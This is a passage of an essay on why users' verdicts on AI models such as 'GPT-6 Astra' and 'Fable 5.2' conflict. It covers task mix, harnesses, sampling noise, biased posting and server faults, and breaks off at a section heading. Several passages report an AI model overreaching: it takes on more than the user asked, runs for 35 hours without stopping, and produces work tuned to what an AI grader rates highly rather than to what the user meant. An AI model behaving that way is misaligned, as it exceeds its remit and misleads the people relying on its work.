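# Why users' reports of AI model quality conflict, and what evaluators can infer from them

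## What a judgment of model quality depends on

Large language models are programs that have learned from large amounts of text to answer questions, write code and, more recently, carry out long jobs with little supervision. A few companies release new ones every few months, along with scores on benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks marked in a fixed way). Within hours, people who have tried the model start publishing their own verdicts, which often conflict, even among people who use such models all day. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, found that most users disliked GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released that November, but some liked it. He thinks the model solves extremely hard problems but often misjudges what the user wanted, so it is very useful to people who can arrange their work to leave little room for misjudgment.

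Anyone who has to choose a model, or evaluate one for others, must decide how to interpret reports like these. Averaging them is usually a mistake, as a single pair of reports can show.

### Two verdicts on GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of version 6.2, on September 3, 2026. The same day Latent Space, a newsletter for engineers who build with AI, published a review based on early access and more than 20 billion tokens of use. (Tokens are the word fragments that models read and write, and companies charge by the token.) The reviewers counted Astra among models that are "fully capable AI Engineers in their own right". They had built about a dozen tools for their own use, four of which replaced paid software. They had also trained a program to play a board game and built a working but incomplete substitute for the hosting services GitHub and Vercel. They often ran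 20 to 50 agents at once under one main agent. At 33 tokens a second and $50 per million tokens, each agent cost about $6 an hour.

Four days later the programmer Armin Ronacher (2026), in *Astra for Coding*, wrote that he did not know how to use the same model for software engineering. He had asked it for a version of the Python language with two new features, let it decide how to organise the work, and left it alone over a weekend. It ran for 35 hours until he switched it off, making 79 commits (saved batches of changes) and adding a net 75,000 lines of code. The run cost about $1,200 and, in his judgment, delivered "absolutely nothing of value". He admitted that prompting a model this way was stupid, but he had since seen the same faults in ordinary programming with Astra. In similar experiments, earlier models had typically stopped sooner and produced software he could at least digest.

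The two reviewers agree more than their conclusions suggest. Ronacher also called Astra incredibly impressive, praised its computer use and 3D work, and enjoyed watching it reverse-engineer his robot vacuum. The reviewers disagree about whether it can do a software engineer's job, and they based their judgments on quite different evidence.

### What differed between the reviewers

Judgments of a model's quality depend partly on the work it is given. Latent Space's writers mostly made new things for their own use, while Ronacher wanted changes to CPython, the standard program for running Python code, which has a large body of existing source code with settled conventions. Some of his complaints depend on those conventions, which a new project does not have. For example, Astra packed several macro calls onto one line of C, a style that CPython's own developers do not use.

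Reports can also conflict when both programmers are working on existing code. That same month, Theo Browne, another programmer, told Astra to find "slop" in his existing codebases, such as useless tests and needless wrapper functions, and reported that it cleaned up a great deal. Ronacher had accused Astra of producing slop. Clearing clutter out of an app and adding language features to an interpreter are different tasks, and a model may well be good at one and bad at the other.

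Judgments of a model also depend on the prompt. Ronacher's problem was that Astra would not stop. Peter Yang of the newsletter *Creator Economy* found that it often explained how to do a task when he wanted it to do the task. OpenAI's prompting guide acknowledges this tendency, and Yang offers his readers a standing instruction to counter it. Users who have added that instruction and users who haven't may accurately report different behaviour.

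None of these people judged the trained language model by itself. They used it through a harness, the software that gives a model its instructions, tools and working loop. Users deal with the served system, which is the model plus its harness, settings, hosting and any stored memory. Ronacher worked in two harnesses. In OpenAI's Codex, he caught helper agents editing C files by cutting and splicing strings in Python when a patch tool was available, and he found the changes nearly impossible to follow. In Pi, Astra mostly used the editing tool and he had less to complain about. The effect of a harness can be very large. Simon Willison (2026) noted Astra's 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning in unfamiliar environments. That score came from a harness adapted to OpenAI's models; on the default harness, Astra scored 62.7%. Operators can also change a served system without changing its name.

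A judgment of quality also depends on the standard the user applies. Ronacher wants code that a human can read, because he has to review it. He granted that code he considers "objectively bad" might be fine in a codebase that only agents maintain. Latent Space's writers cared whether the result worked, and compared its price with a junior engineer's pay. They and Ronacher could disagree about the same file without either side being mistaken. *From Feelings to Metrics* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2026) defines "vibe-testing", the informal testing of models with one's own prompts, as personalised in both what users test and how they judge the answer.

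Expectations are harder to determine. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called Astra a "generational leap" and said he personally believes the company has reached artificial general intelligence, as Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). A week after the launch, the blog post *It's just a model* (2026) described "whiplash" between the excitement and the experience of using Astra. A user who expected general intelligence and one who expected a somewhat better coding assistant could see identical output and write opposite reviews. We can't tell from Ronacher's and Latent Space's posts whether anything like that happened to them.

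The last factor is luck. Models generate text partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a good result one day and a bad one the next. Ronacher's weekend was a single sample. The Latent Space review drew on many more, though a launch-day review tends to lead with the projects that succeeded.

This pair differs in too many ways to show which difference mattered. Yang's review is more useful because one person wrote both verdicts. After less than a week, he decided to use Astra for games, strategic thinking and one-off computer tasks. He kept GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, for his established workflows because Astra repeatedly failed to follow some of his formatting rules for podcast production. He reached both verdicts in the same week, presumably with the same expectations, so a change of task was enough to change his verdict.

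### How two users can both be right

In an invented example, model A succeeds on 80% of new front-end tasks (building the part of a website that visitors see) and 40% of maintenance tasks (repairing or extending old code). Model B's success rates are 60% and 55%. Each kind of task is a stratum, a subgroup that evaluators can analyse separately, and a person's task mix is the share of their use that falls in each stratum.

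Write *p* for the share of front-end work. The overall success rates are then

A: 0.80*p* + 0.40(1 − *p*) = 0.40 + 0.40*p*

B: 0.60*p* + 0.55(1 − *p*) = 0.55 + 0.05*p*

| Front-end share of use | A succeeds | B succeeds | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 72% | 59% | A, by 13 points |
| 50% | 60% | 57.5% | A, by 2.5 points |
| about 43% | 57% | 57% | neither |
| 20% | 48% | 56% | B, by 8 points |

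A user whose work is 80% front-end and 20% maintenance correctly finds that A wins comfortably, while a user with the reverse mix correctly finds that B wins. A leads by 20 points on front-end work and B leads by 15 on maintenance, so the models tie when 0.20*p* = 0.15(1 − *p*), where *p* is the front-end share. This gives *p* = 3/7, or about 43%, and A wins for any larger share.

Now suppose a website gathers results from both kinds of user and publishes one average. If each kind contributes half the results, front-end tasks make up 50% of the pool and A wins by 2.5 points, a margin that neither kind of user ever experiences. If the maintenance people contribute 70% of the results, the front-end share drops to 38% and B wins, 56.9% to 55.2%. The models are the same as before. Only the crowd changed, and the average reports the crowd's mix. (Popular rankings built from users' votes apply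 a more elaborate formula, the Bradley–Terry model, but they too pool whatever prompts people happen to bring.)

A real average can hide differences between kinds of task in this way. CodeRabbit, which sells automated code review, tested Astra on its own review tasks and found a modest overall gain over GPT-5.6 Sol. On harder reviews, which require connecting changes across several files, Astra's relative advantage grew to 20%. The company calls the result early and directional, and it has a product to sell. Still, the overall figure would mislead teams that review mostly complex changes or mostly one-line fixes.

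If A's success rate on maintenance were 60% instead of 40%, A would be the better choice for everyone, whatever their mix of tasks. Differences in task mix can produce opposite but correct verdicts only if each model is better on some kind of task. When one model is far ahead, it may be better on every kind. Dan Luu (2026) makes the same exception in *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, where he says he thinks flat statements that "X is better than Y" are generally wrong unless the gap in capability is very large.

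When two models are close in quality, which one is better can depend on the task. When OpenAI released GPT-5.5, Luu found some users saying that it was so much better than GPT-5.4 that it worked out cheaper, and others saying that it went off task, overthought and cost more for no benefit. Every claim he had read was true of some task. In one of his own three small tests, which asked for faster code, GPT-5.4 got better results for much less money. In another, which asked for a program to play the game Lost Cities, GPT-5.5 was substantially better.

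### Real difference, bad measurement or chance

Users can also misjudge which model suits their own work because they measure badly. For example, A is the better model for the user with the 80/20 mix. If A is new, she may save it for the jobs that B, her old model, struggled with, which are mostly maintenance, and leave the easy front-end work to B. If A ends up with a 20/80 mix while B keeps an 80/20 one, she sees A succeed 48% of the time and B 59%, and she concludes that B suits her better. Her conclusion is wrong even though her records are accurate, because she gave the two models different work. People also make simpler mistakes. Max Bittker, who runs a start-up that builds training environments for AI, told Luu about people who marvel at a new model and then discover that they were still using the old one.

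Users' reports can conflict by chance even when nobody makes a mistake. Suppose many developers try each of the two invented models on five front-end tasks, where A's true advantage is 20 points. About 14% of them will see B come out ahead, and another 21% will see a tie. With 25 tasks per model, about 4% will see B ahead. The 2.5-point gap in the evenly mixed pool is much smaller, so similar reliability takes more than 2,000 tasks per model, far more than users run before posting an opinion.

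Results from real coding work can be just as noisy. In Luu's code-speed test, repeated runs of GPT-5.5 at one setting had a standard deviation of 0.075, on a scale where 1.0 means no speed-up. The average scores of the best and worst GPT set-ups he tried differed by only 0.069. Chance can also exaggerate a real difference. Luu tested an instruction that makes a model answer tersely, and after two runs it seemed to cut the average cost by 69%, from $40.38 to $12.45. After 50 runs, the saving was 26%.

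So when two users contradict each other, they may have measured different things and both be right, at least one of them may have measured badly, or the difference may be luck. These explanations would lead to different results if people repeated the comparison. Suppose the front-end user and the maintenance user each run both models on both sets of tasks many times, through the same served system, with an agreed definition of success and the models' names hidden. If the difference is real, both users will find A ahead on the front-end set and B ahead on the maintenance set, and the leads will persist as they add runs. If it was chance, the original lead will shrink towards zero or keep changing sides.

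Bad measurement is hard to detect because repetition alone does not expose it. A user who has selected the wrong model in a menu will reach the same wrong verdict a hundred times. An evaluator can expose the error by checking the log for which model ran, giving both models the same tasks with their names hidden, and seeing whether the verdict changes.

Two of the causes at work in the Astra reviews, server faults and users' expectations, can lead to either a valid judgment or a measurement error. Someone on a faulty server can correctly report that the service was bad on Tuesday, but he mismeasures the model if he reports that the model is bad. A user who demands more of an expensive model is applying a stricter criterion, which is a real difference between him and a more easygoing user. But a user who thinks the same answer is cleverer because of the name on it is making an error, which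 hiding the name would remove.

Even a careful observer may be unable to tell which of the three explains a result. Luu and the handful of people he asked all found that Anthropic's Opus 4.8 invented bad explanations more often than GPT-5.5 did. Two benchmarks that seem to measure this show the opposite by a wide margin. He considered that the benchmarks might measure a different kind of invention from the one that appears in debugging, that he and his acquaintances had been unlucky, or that they were using Opus wrongly. He suspects the first, but wrote that he would have to run some fairly expensive experiments to have any confidence in it.

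## Practitioners' reports and how users test models

Like Luu, many people who try models themselves have found one that did not match its benchmark scores. In a survey published in April 2026, Itzhak and colleagues asked 51 people whether a model had ever "felt" significantly different from what its scores suggested, and 86% said yes. Of the respondents, 82% said they had vibe-tested models, most often by trying tasks from their own work or comparing several models' answers side by side. Some kept a set of favourite prompts, gave deliberately vague instructions, or repeated a prompt to see whether the answer stayed the same.

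When respondents judged the answers, 92% looked for correctness, 59% for clarity and 41% for fit with their workflow. Asked what benchmarks fail to measure, they most often named fit with workflow and style. Since they test partly for things they think benchmarks leave out, their verdicts should sometimes differ from benchmark scores.

The sample is a poor basis for conclusions about users in general. The researchers recruited volunteers on social media, and 92% of them used AI every day. About half were AI experts, and only three people (6%) were non-technical. People who enjoy testing models are probably also more willing to answer a survey about it. The 86% figure includes anyone who had ever noticed a mismatch, so someone who noticed one in three years counts the same as someone who notices one at every release. The answers also can't show whether the benchmark or the user was wrong.

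### What users vary when they test

To find out what vibe-tests consist of, the same researchers collected 40 public comparisons of models from blogs, news sites, Reddit and YouTube. Each comparison had to name specific models, describe at least one concrete prompt or task, and give a qualitative judgment. Two language models, which the researchers had chosen by vibe-testing, extracted the individual tests and proposed labels for them. The researchers corrected the results by hand and merged them with lists of their own.

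In one of these tests, a reviewer for the website Tom's Guide asked two models to explain a concept to a non-technical audience in terms of cooking. The reviewer then read the answers side by side and commented on how intuitive and methodical they were.

The researchers list seven things that users vary in the test:

- the type of task
- its complexity or scope
- the real-world context that the prompt supplies
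- the persona or audience it sets up
- how much it leaves unspecified
- how tight its constraints are
- whether it comes with reference material

They list eleven factors in how users judge models. One is how the user sets up the comparison, and another is correctness. The rest concern what it is like to use the model: clarity, mental effort, style and tone, fit with the workflow, friction or loss of control, handling of ambiguity, reliability, trustworthiness, and how human the model seems.

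The lists help show where the disagreement over GPT-6 Astra lies. Ronacher set a very large task, left most of it unspecified, and complained mainly about mental effort and loss of control. The lists omit price, although it mattered a good deal to Ronacher, Latent Space and Luu.

A hand-picked collection of 40 reports shows the range of things people do, but not how common each one is. The entry rules also excluded any post that called a model brilliant or useless without describing a test, and launch days produce plenty of those. (A separate experiment in the same paper found that rewriting prompts for particular kinds of user can change which model wins.)

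### GPT-5, August 2025

OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, 2025. *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) called it the company's best model for coding and for agentic tasks, in which a model works through many steps using tools. GPT-5 scored 74.9% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of repairs to real software projects, and 88% on Aider polyglot, a test of code editing in several programming languages. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had been promoting the model for months, and the company said it made ChatGPT a Ph.D.-level expert.

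Bloomberg's *OpenAI's GPT-5 Met With Mixed Reviews, Confusion in First Day* (2025) reported mixed reviews in the first 24 hours after GPT-5's release. Simon Willison was among the people with early access who praised it, with caveats. He called it "my new favorite model" but also described it as "competent", a more modest claim than OpenAI had made.

Mihai Criveti, an engineer at IBM who works on AI agents, got access to GPT-5 at about 2 a.m. on August 8 and spent the night trying prompts. In IBM's *GPT-5 wants to be your coder, tutor and thought partner*, he said the model was "particularly good at tool calling", which means sending requests to outside programs such as a search engine or a database. He also found it much more reliable, at a price that made agents affordable to run. He and his colleague Chris Hay were less enthusiastic about its coding, the improvement OpenAI had advertised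 most.

Users' reports conflict partly because users do different tasks. Criveti builds agents, which depend on tool calls, so he had good reason to be pleased with a model that had improved at tool calling, even if its coding impressed him less. A programmer who never builds agents would not have noticed the improvement Criveti liked best.

But Willison's remarks name no task, so a difference in tasks cannot explain why he was happier than the critics. The critics may have expected a Ph.D.-level expert and been disappointed by a model that was only "competent". People may also have been using different systems. Hay noted that OpenAI had put a router in front of GPT-5, software that passes each request to one of several models, and operators' records show that faults caused some complaints about new releases. Criveti had also used the model for only one night before giving his verdict.

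### GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026

Reactions to GPT-6.2 Astra were harsher. Theo Browne, who had praised the previous Astra for cleaning up his code, tested the new one early and called it the worst model release in OpenAI's history. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 also reported his praise for the model in *OpenAI翻车！GPT-6.2 Astra被批“史上最差”，内部员工连夜弃用* (2026). He found it an excellent reviewer that caught problems other models missed. He thought it was world-class at 3D work and games and extraordinarily good at operating a computer. He said its code had improved a great deal, it wrote good instructions for helper agents, and it occasionally came up with a brilliant new solution.

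But the new test on ts-rust, a project Browne had set up to test models, ran for seven days with no progress, according to 新智元's summary. The task is to rewrite TypeScript, a widely used programming language, in another language, Rust. Browne had already spent more than $300,000 on tokens for the project.

Matt Shumer, the former chief executive of the AI writing company HyperWrite, said 6.2 performed awfully in his own tests and was basically unusable, and he declined to review it further. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, called the model amazing, said it surpassed top human intelligence in some domains, and looked forward to the scientific discoveries people would make with it.

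The tasks explain Browne's individual judgments quite well. Reviewing code is a bounded job, and the user can check each problem the model reports. Rewriting a language implementation takes a long series of decisions, any of which can send the work in the wrong direction. This fits Mowshowitz's view that Astra is strong on hard problems and weak at working out what the user wants. Browne found both the strengths and the weakness himself, as Yang did with the previous version.

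The tasks don't explain Browne's overall verdict, though, since he listed half a dozen strengths and still hated the model. A reader would need to know how much each item matters to him to understand how the list led to "worst release ever". Someone who makes games could read the same list and buy a subscription. Browne's view of the previous release, GPT-6 Astra, was also hard to summarize. Latent Space's digest of reactions names him both in the dispute over its benchmark results and among its most enthusiastic testers.

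Shumer names no task in his rejection, so it explains nothing on its own. In *My GPT-6 Astra Review*, Shumer (2026) had written in September that the previous version "won me back" and that he would recommend it to almost anyone. He singled out how well it understood intent and dealt with ambiguity, which is where Mowshowitz finds 6.2 so poor. Given that praise, a general dislike of OpenAI's models can't be the reason for the rejection. A real change between versions could explain it, but so could a change in the work he gave the model or a fault in the early-access service, and readers can't tell which because he didn't describe his tests.

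Mowshowitz records that Altman, when announcing the models, conceded that OpenAI had "more work ahead of us on making the models nice to work with". A chief executive has good reason to play down such a complaint, so his partial agreement is stronger evidence than another angry post would be. The report in 新智元 that OpenAI's own engineers had stopped using Astra for daily work is much weaker evidence. It relies on unnamed sources, and the engineers reportedly switched to a model called GPT-6.2 Sol Ultrafast, so they may have just wanted more speed.

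### Verdicts divided by task

Some reviewers recommend models for particular tasks instead of giving an overall verdict. The staff of *Every*, a business and technology newsletter, tried GPT-6 Astra on their own projects, including a training course built from interviews with employees and a "cozy island" scene. Katie Parrott reported that the staff would try Astra for writing, consulting work and visual prototypes, but would stay with Anthropic's Fable 5.1 for a complicated product. Readers can use that advice without knowing how much time the staff spend on each kind of work.

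Judging models separately for each kind of task also shows why some people see no improvement in a new one. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Mowshowitz (2026) judged Fable 5.2 no better than the cheaper Opus 5.5 for most everyday purposes, worse for editing, and worth using for difficult, complex or long tasks. If he is right, someone who tries Fable 5.2 on ordinary emails will correctly report no improvement, because both models handle such requests well.

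### What one success or one failure shows

The bioinformatics blogger Stephen Turner tried Fable 5.2 by asking it for the most impressive thing he could share with his readers. It made a web page that turns a typed sentence into DNA code, breaks the code into short pieces with errors, as a sequencing machine would, and tries to reassemble them (Turner, 2026, *Do something interesting with Fable 5.2*). This took one prompt and about 15 minutes, and used about 5% of his weekly allowance on a $20-a-month plan. Turner published the page and its source code.

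This is good evidence that Fable 5.2 can build a small program of that kind from a single prompt, and anyone can check by running the program. But Turner let the model choose what to build, so it could choose something it does well. An employer who needs a particular program is setting a harder test.

A single reported success doesn't show how often a model succeeds. Suppose a model succeeds at a task only 10% of the time and 20 people each try it once. The chance that at least one person gets a success is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. If only people who get a success post their results, readers will probably see a real success at a task the model usually fails. One person who tries 20 times and publishes only the best attempt produces the same effect.

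A failure is harder to interpret because many things besides the model can cause it. Turner warned that anyone doing real biology with Fable 5.2 will probably hit a guardrail, a safety restriction that blocks the request. A biologist stopped this way can accurately report that the product was no use to her, but she has learned almost nothing about whether the model could have done the work. The blog post *It's just a model* likewise attributes GPT-6 Astra's failures mostly to missing context and agency, not to "horsepower". Its author says he made no formal comparison and just tried a couple of problems he was working on.

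One well-documented success shows that a model can do a task under some conditions, while one failure shows only that it doesn't always do it under the conditions of that attempt. To show that it can't do the task at all, a tester would have to rule out that a better prompt, a different harness, more background information or other settings would help. Nobody can try everything, but inability becomes more likely as competent people vary these things and keep failing. Browne's seven days without progress are weaker evidence of the model's limits than such repeated failures would be, but they are still a serious warning to anyone planning to leave the model alone with a similar project for a week.

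The asymmetry holds only if someone has checked the success. Mowshowitz thinks Astra is very good at producing work that an AI grader will rate highly, which may differ from what the user meant. A screenshot of an app that looks finished, or the model's own statement that all tests pass, is therefore much weaker evidence than code that other people can run.

### Why counting posts does not give a rate

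A single user report can't show how often a model succeeds or fails. Counting hundreds of them gives a biased rate when people are more likely to post about one outcome than the other.

Suppose 10,000 people each try a new model once, and it succeeds for 6,000 of them and fails for 4,000. If 1 in 20 of the people it failed for post a complaint, there are 200 complaints. If 1 in 100 of the people it succeeded for post praise, there are 60 posts of praise. A reader who finds all 260 posts sees that 77% are complaints, even though the model worked for 60% of the people who tried it.

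Collecting more posts does not help. With 100,000 users there would be 2,000 complaints among 2,600 posts, which is still 77%. Users who see a failure are five times as likely to post as users who see a success, so the odds of a complaint among the posts (200 to 60) are five times the odds of failure among the users (4,000 to 6,000). Someone who sees only the posts doesn't know that the multiplier is five. The same posts would imply a failure rate of 77% if the multiplier were one, and about 14% if it were 20.

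Comparing releases by their share of complaints is no safer, because the multiplier can change. The first row of this table repeats the example above, and the other rows use a different success rate or different posting habits.

| Users who succeed | Failures posted | Successes posted | Complaints | Praise | Complaints as share of posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1 in 20 | 1 in 100 | 200 | 60 | 77% |
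| 70% | 1 in 20 | 1 in 100 | 150 | 70 | 68% |
| 70% | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 | 300 | 70 | 81% |
| 60% | 1 in 100 | 1 in 20 | 40 | 300 | 12% |

The model in the third row is better than the one in the first, but it attracts more complaints because disappointed users are more likely to post, as could happen after a much-hyped launch. In the last row, satisfied users are more likely to post. This may happen in the first hours after a release, when many of the people posting have early access and impressive demonstrations to show. The strongest praise for GPT-6 Astra in Latent Space's digest came from OpenAI staff, partners, benchmark authors and early testers. All these posting rates are invented, and nobody outside the companies is well placed to measure the real ones. Mowshowitz's finding that most feedback on 6.2 was negative is therefore good evidence about the feedback but weaker evidence about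 how often the model fails.

Counting reports also assumes that they are independent, and many aren't. 新智元 wrote that early testers had collectively attacked GPT-6.2 Astra, and it quoted two by name in support, Browne and Shumer. A reader who then sees Browne's verdict in a news story, a newsletter and a dozen reposts may mistake one man's experience for several pieces of evidence. If 200 complaints are ten original reports repeated 20 times each, they amount to ten observations.

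Reports can depend on each other in less obvious ways. Turner adapted his prompt from a post by Ethan Mollick, who writes about using AI, so two enthusiastic accounts of Fable 5.2 partly share a test. If that kind of prompt makes the model look better than it is, it does so in both accounts. Someone who has read that a model ignores instructions will also probably watch for that.

### What expert testers notice

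Expert testers sometimes notice what the metrics miss, which is a reason not to ignore the posts and rely on metrics alone. In April 2025, OpenAI's own testers had misgivings about a ChatGPT update, but the company released it anyway and soon withdrew it.

The November reactions contain another possible case. GPT-6.2 Astra took the overall lead on the GDPx benchmark and scored 37.6% for alignment (roughly, acting as people intend), against 9.3% for the previous best model. The research firm SemiAnalysis traced much of the gain to healthcare and insurance tasks, where Astra asks permission before acting and does not leak personal data. Mowshowitz quoted this result and still considered the model "pretty misaligned", partly because it often takes on more than the user asked for. Both assessments can be right, because asking before acting on a patient's records and keeping to the scope of a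 programming request are different kinds of good behaviour. A score for the first will not reveal a problem with the second, though a tester may notice one within an afternoon.

Experts have some advantages in reporting on models. Browne uses ts-rust as a standing test, so he can compare a new model with others on the same job, and he can describe what went wrong in enough detail for somebody else to look for it. This makes his report more useful than many posts that say only that the model has got worse. But his expertise doesn't make him a representative user, and one project can't give a failure rate.

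The famous cases don't show how often such experts are right, because people remember the testers whose warnings came true and forget those who raised false alarms. An evaluator can treat an expert's complaint as a hypothesis without deciding how far to trust the expert. If Browne says that Astra makes no progress on a large rewrite, the evaluator can give several models a set of large rewrites, run each more than once, and count how often each model succeeds.

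## When users were not served the same system

Counting a model's successes makes sense only if everyone using a model of that name gets the same system, and often they don't. Some of the best evidence comes from Anthropic and OpenAI, which have investigated waves of complaints about their own models and published what they found, Anthropic twice.

### Claude in August and September 2025

In August 2025, some users of Anthropic's Claude models complained that the answers had got worse, while others noticed no change. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) attributed the worse answers to three faults in the company's servers.

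From August 5, one fault sent 0.8% of ordinary requests for Anthropic's Sonnet 4 model to servers set up to take in a million tokens at once. A routine load-balancing change on August 29 increased the share of misrouted requests, which peaked at 16% during one hour on August 31. Kellogg (2025) noted in *Anthropic full postmortem* that the routing was also "sticky", so a session that reached a wrong server tended to stay there. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in that period had at least one message that was sent to the wrong server.

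Fewer than four in a million requests made to Claude through Google's cloud service, Vertex AI, went to the wrong server. One Hacker News commenter who used Claude Code through Vertex said they had never noticed any degradation. That commenter and a subscriber stuck on a wrong server could have given contradictory reports that were both accurate.

The other two faults affected how Claude chose each token. A model gives every possible next token a probability, and the software then picks one of the more likely ones. A misconfiguration sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense, so Thai or Chinese characters could appear in an English answer. According to Rootly, a company that sells incident-management software, a separate bug in a compiler (the program that translates code for the chips) sometimes dropped the most probable token. According to FAUN.dev, Anthropic corrected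 the misconfiguration on September 2 and fixed the compiler problem for Haiku 3.5 on September 4 and for Opus 3 on September 12. It finished correcting the routing on Amazon's cloud on September 18.

Anthropic's own evaluations missed the faults for weeks, partly, the company said, because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The company also said that the early complaints looked like normal variation in feedback. Averaging also obscures a fault that affects few requests. As an invented example, suppose that being sent to the wrong server cuts the success rate on a set of tasks from 80% to 40%. If 0.8% of requests go there, the overall rate falls to 79.7%, a drop that would be hard to notice. If 16% do, it falls to 73.6%. But a user whose session stays on that server gets a 40% success rate throughout.

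Anthropic also said that it never lowers quality because of demand, time of day or server load. Outsiders can't check that statement or the percentages, but they have some reason to believe the faults were real, since a company gains little by inventing embarrassing ones.

### Claude Code in spring 2026

The next wave of complaints concerned Claude Code. Fortune (2026) reported cancelled subscriptions and quoted a senior AI executive at the chip company AMD calling the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks". In late April, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the problem to three changes in the software around the model. These changes did not affect people who called the models directly through the API, the interface for programmers.

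| Change | In force, 2026 | Whose work it affected |
|---|---|---|
| Medium reasoning effort by default, instead of high | March 4 to April 7 | Users of Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 who kept the default |
| Repeated deletion of earlier reasoning | March 26 to April 10 | Users of the same models who returned to a session after more than an hour |
| An instruction to write briefly | April 16 to April 20 | Users of Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 |

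Reasoning effort controls how long a model thinks before it answers or acts. Anthropic lowered the default because some users had waited so long that the program seemed frozen. The company knew from its tests that the lower setting slightly reduced intelligence and greatly shortened waits on most tasks, but it misjudged how users would feel about this trade-off. Although it added notices that the setting could be changed, most users kept the new default.

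The second change was a bug. Claude Code normally keeps the model's reasoning in the conversation so that the model can later refer to why it made an edit. Anthropic meant to clear old reasoning once, when a user returned to an idle session. Instead, the program cleared it on every turn after that, leaving Claude with less and less record of why it had done things. Users complained that it was forgetful and repeated itself. A developer who left a session idle over a long lunch could have hit this bug every day, while a colleague who started a new session for each job would never have seen it.

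The bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of test and Anthropic's own use of the product. It arose only in stale sessions, and an unrelated change to the display suppressed it in most command-line sessions, so staff missed it even when they tested the public version. Engineers took more than a week to find it.

The third change was an instruction to write no more than 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in a final answer, unless the task needed more detail. Several weeks of testing had shown no harm. Anthropic later ran a broader set of evaluations, removing lines from the instructions one at a time, and one evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. The company had introduced the instruction on the day it launched Opus 4.7, so for four days everyone who tried the new model in Claude Code used it with that instruction. API users could form a fairer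 first impression because the instruction didn't apply to them.

The timing of the problems alone would have produced conflicting reviews. A user of Opus 4.6 in Claude Code could have run into two of them at once in early April, none between April 11 and April 15, and a different one on April 16. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) likewise found that the problems users saw depended on when they used the tool and which features they used.

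Anthropic's account doesn't include the share of users affected by any of the changes, and a 3% drop on one evaluation is much less severe than "unusable" suggests. The executive may have been working in long sessions where much of the reasoning had been deleted. The evaluations may also have contained few tasks as hard as AMD's. Some of the anger may have been unrelated to these changes, but we can't tell how much from Anthropic's account.

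### What OpenAI did not find in Codex

In October 2025, OpenAI investigated similar complaints about its coding agent, Codex. The complaints had grown since GPT-5-Codex launched on September 15, although the company's usage figures showed nothing wrong. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that the Codex team found no single large problem that would explain a steady decline.

During the search, all OpenAI employees switched to the setup that customers used. Engineers ran evaluations on each kind of hardware and each recent version of the program, and built statistical models to see whether users were more likely to leave after particular machines had served them. They ruled out several possible causes, including two months of changes to the prompts and the option to search the web.

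The team did find smaller problems. Some older hardware performed slightly worse, and they removed it. A bug made the model switch languages in mid-sentence, but in fewer than 0.25% of sessions. When a conversation grew too long, Codex used a feature called compaction, in which the model summarises the conversation and starts again from the summary. Performance fell with each compaction in a session, and a growing share of sessions used compaction. Users had also connected more outside tools to Codex, and the team recommended simpler setups.

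Part of any decline may have come from the way people worked. Someone who gave Codex small jobs in fresh sessions and someone who kept one conversation going for days were using different systems, even on identical servers. The remaining complaints could have come from chance, raised expectations, disappointed users posting more, or a fault that the team missed, as Anthropic's team missed one the following spring. Tibo gives few numerical results, so readers can't tell how large a drop had to be for the evaluations to detect it.

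### Effort, harness and routing

Operators eventually repair their faults, but other differences last as long as people choose different settings. Scores on ARC-AGI-3, the test of reasoning in unfamiliar games, show how large these differences can be. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the model's scores at six levels of effort in two harnesses. The standard harness is the same for every company's models, while the adapted one uses OpenAI's own features for managing a long conversation.

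| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Adapted harness |
|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Testers would conclude that effort matters enormously if they used the standard harness, and hardly at all if they used the adapted one. More effort didn't always help, since low effort did worse than none in the standard harness.

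The next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, also showed a gap. ARC Prize's *Results* lists a score of 100% in November, but *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports only 70.3% in the standard harness. The choice of harness also changed which model came first. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 led in the standard harness with 81.2%, but its best score on ARC Prize's list, presumably also from an adapted harness, is 97.72%, behind Astra's 100%.

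OpenAI had explained the cause in July, when it was puzzled by the low scores of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. The model could see a record of its moves and some brief notes, but had to work the game out again each time. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness dropped the oldest moves as well. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. Losing earlier reasoning also made Claude Code forgetful in March.

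OpenAI prefers the setup in which its models do best. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that one standard setup without any provider's special settings makes the comparison fair. ARC Prize now publishes both scores. For someone choosing a product, the adapted score is probably the better guide, because customers get those features in ChatGPT and Codex. But these games reward remembering what was learned over many moves, so a harness should matter much less for a single short question.

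Automatic routing, which OpenAI used for GPT-5 in ChatGPT, can switch a user to a different model from one message to the next. The day after GPT-5's release, Sam Altman wrote that the router had been broken for part of launch day, which made GPT-5 seem much stupider than it was. Some users who disagreed about GPT-5 that day may therefore have been judging different models, though nobody has shown how many.

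### One open-weight model, many hosts

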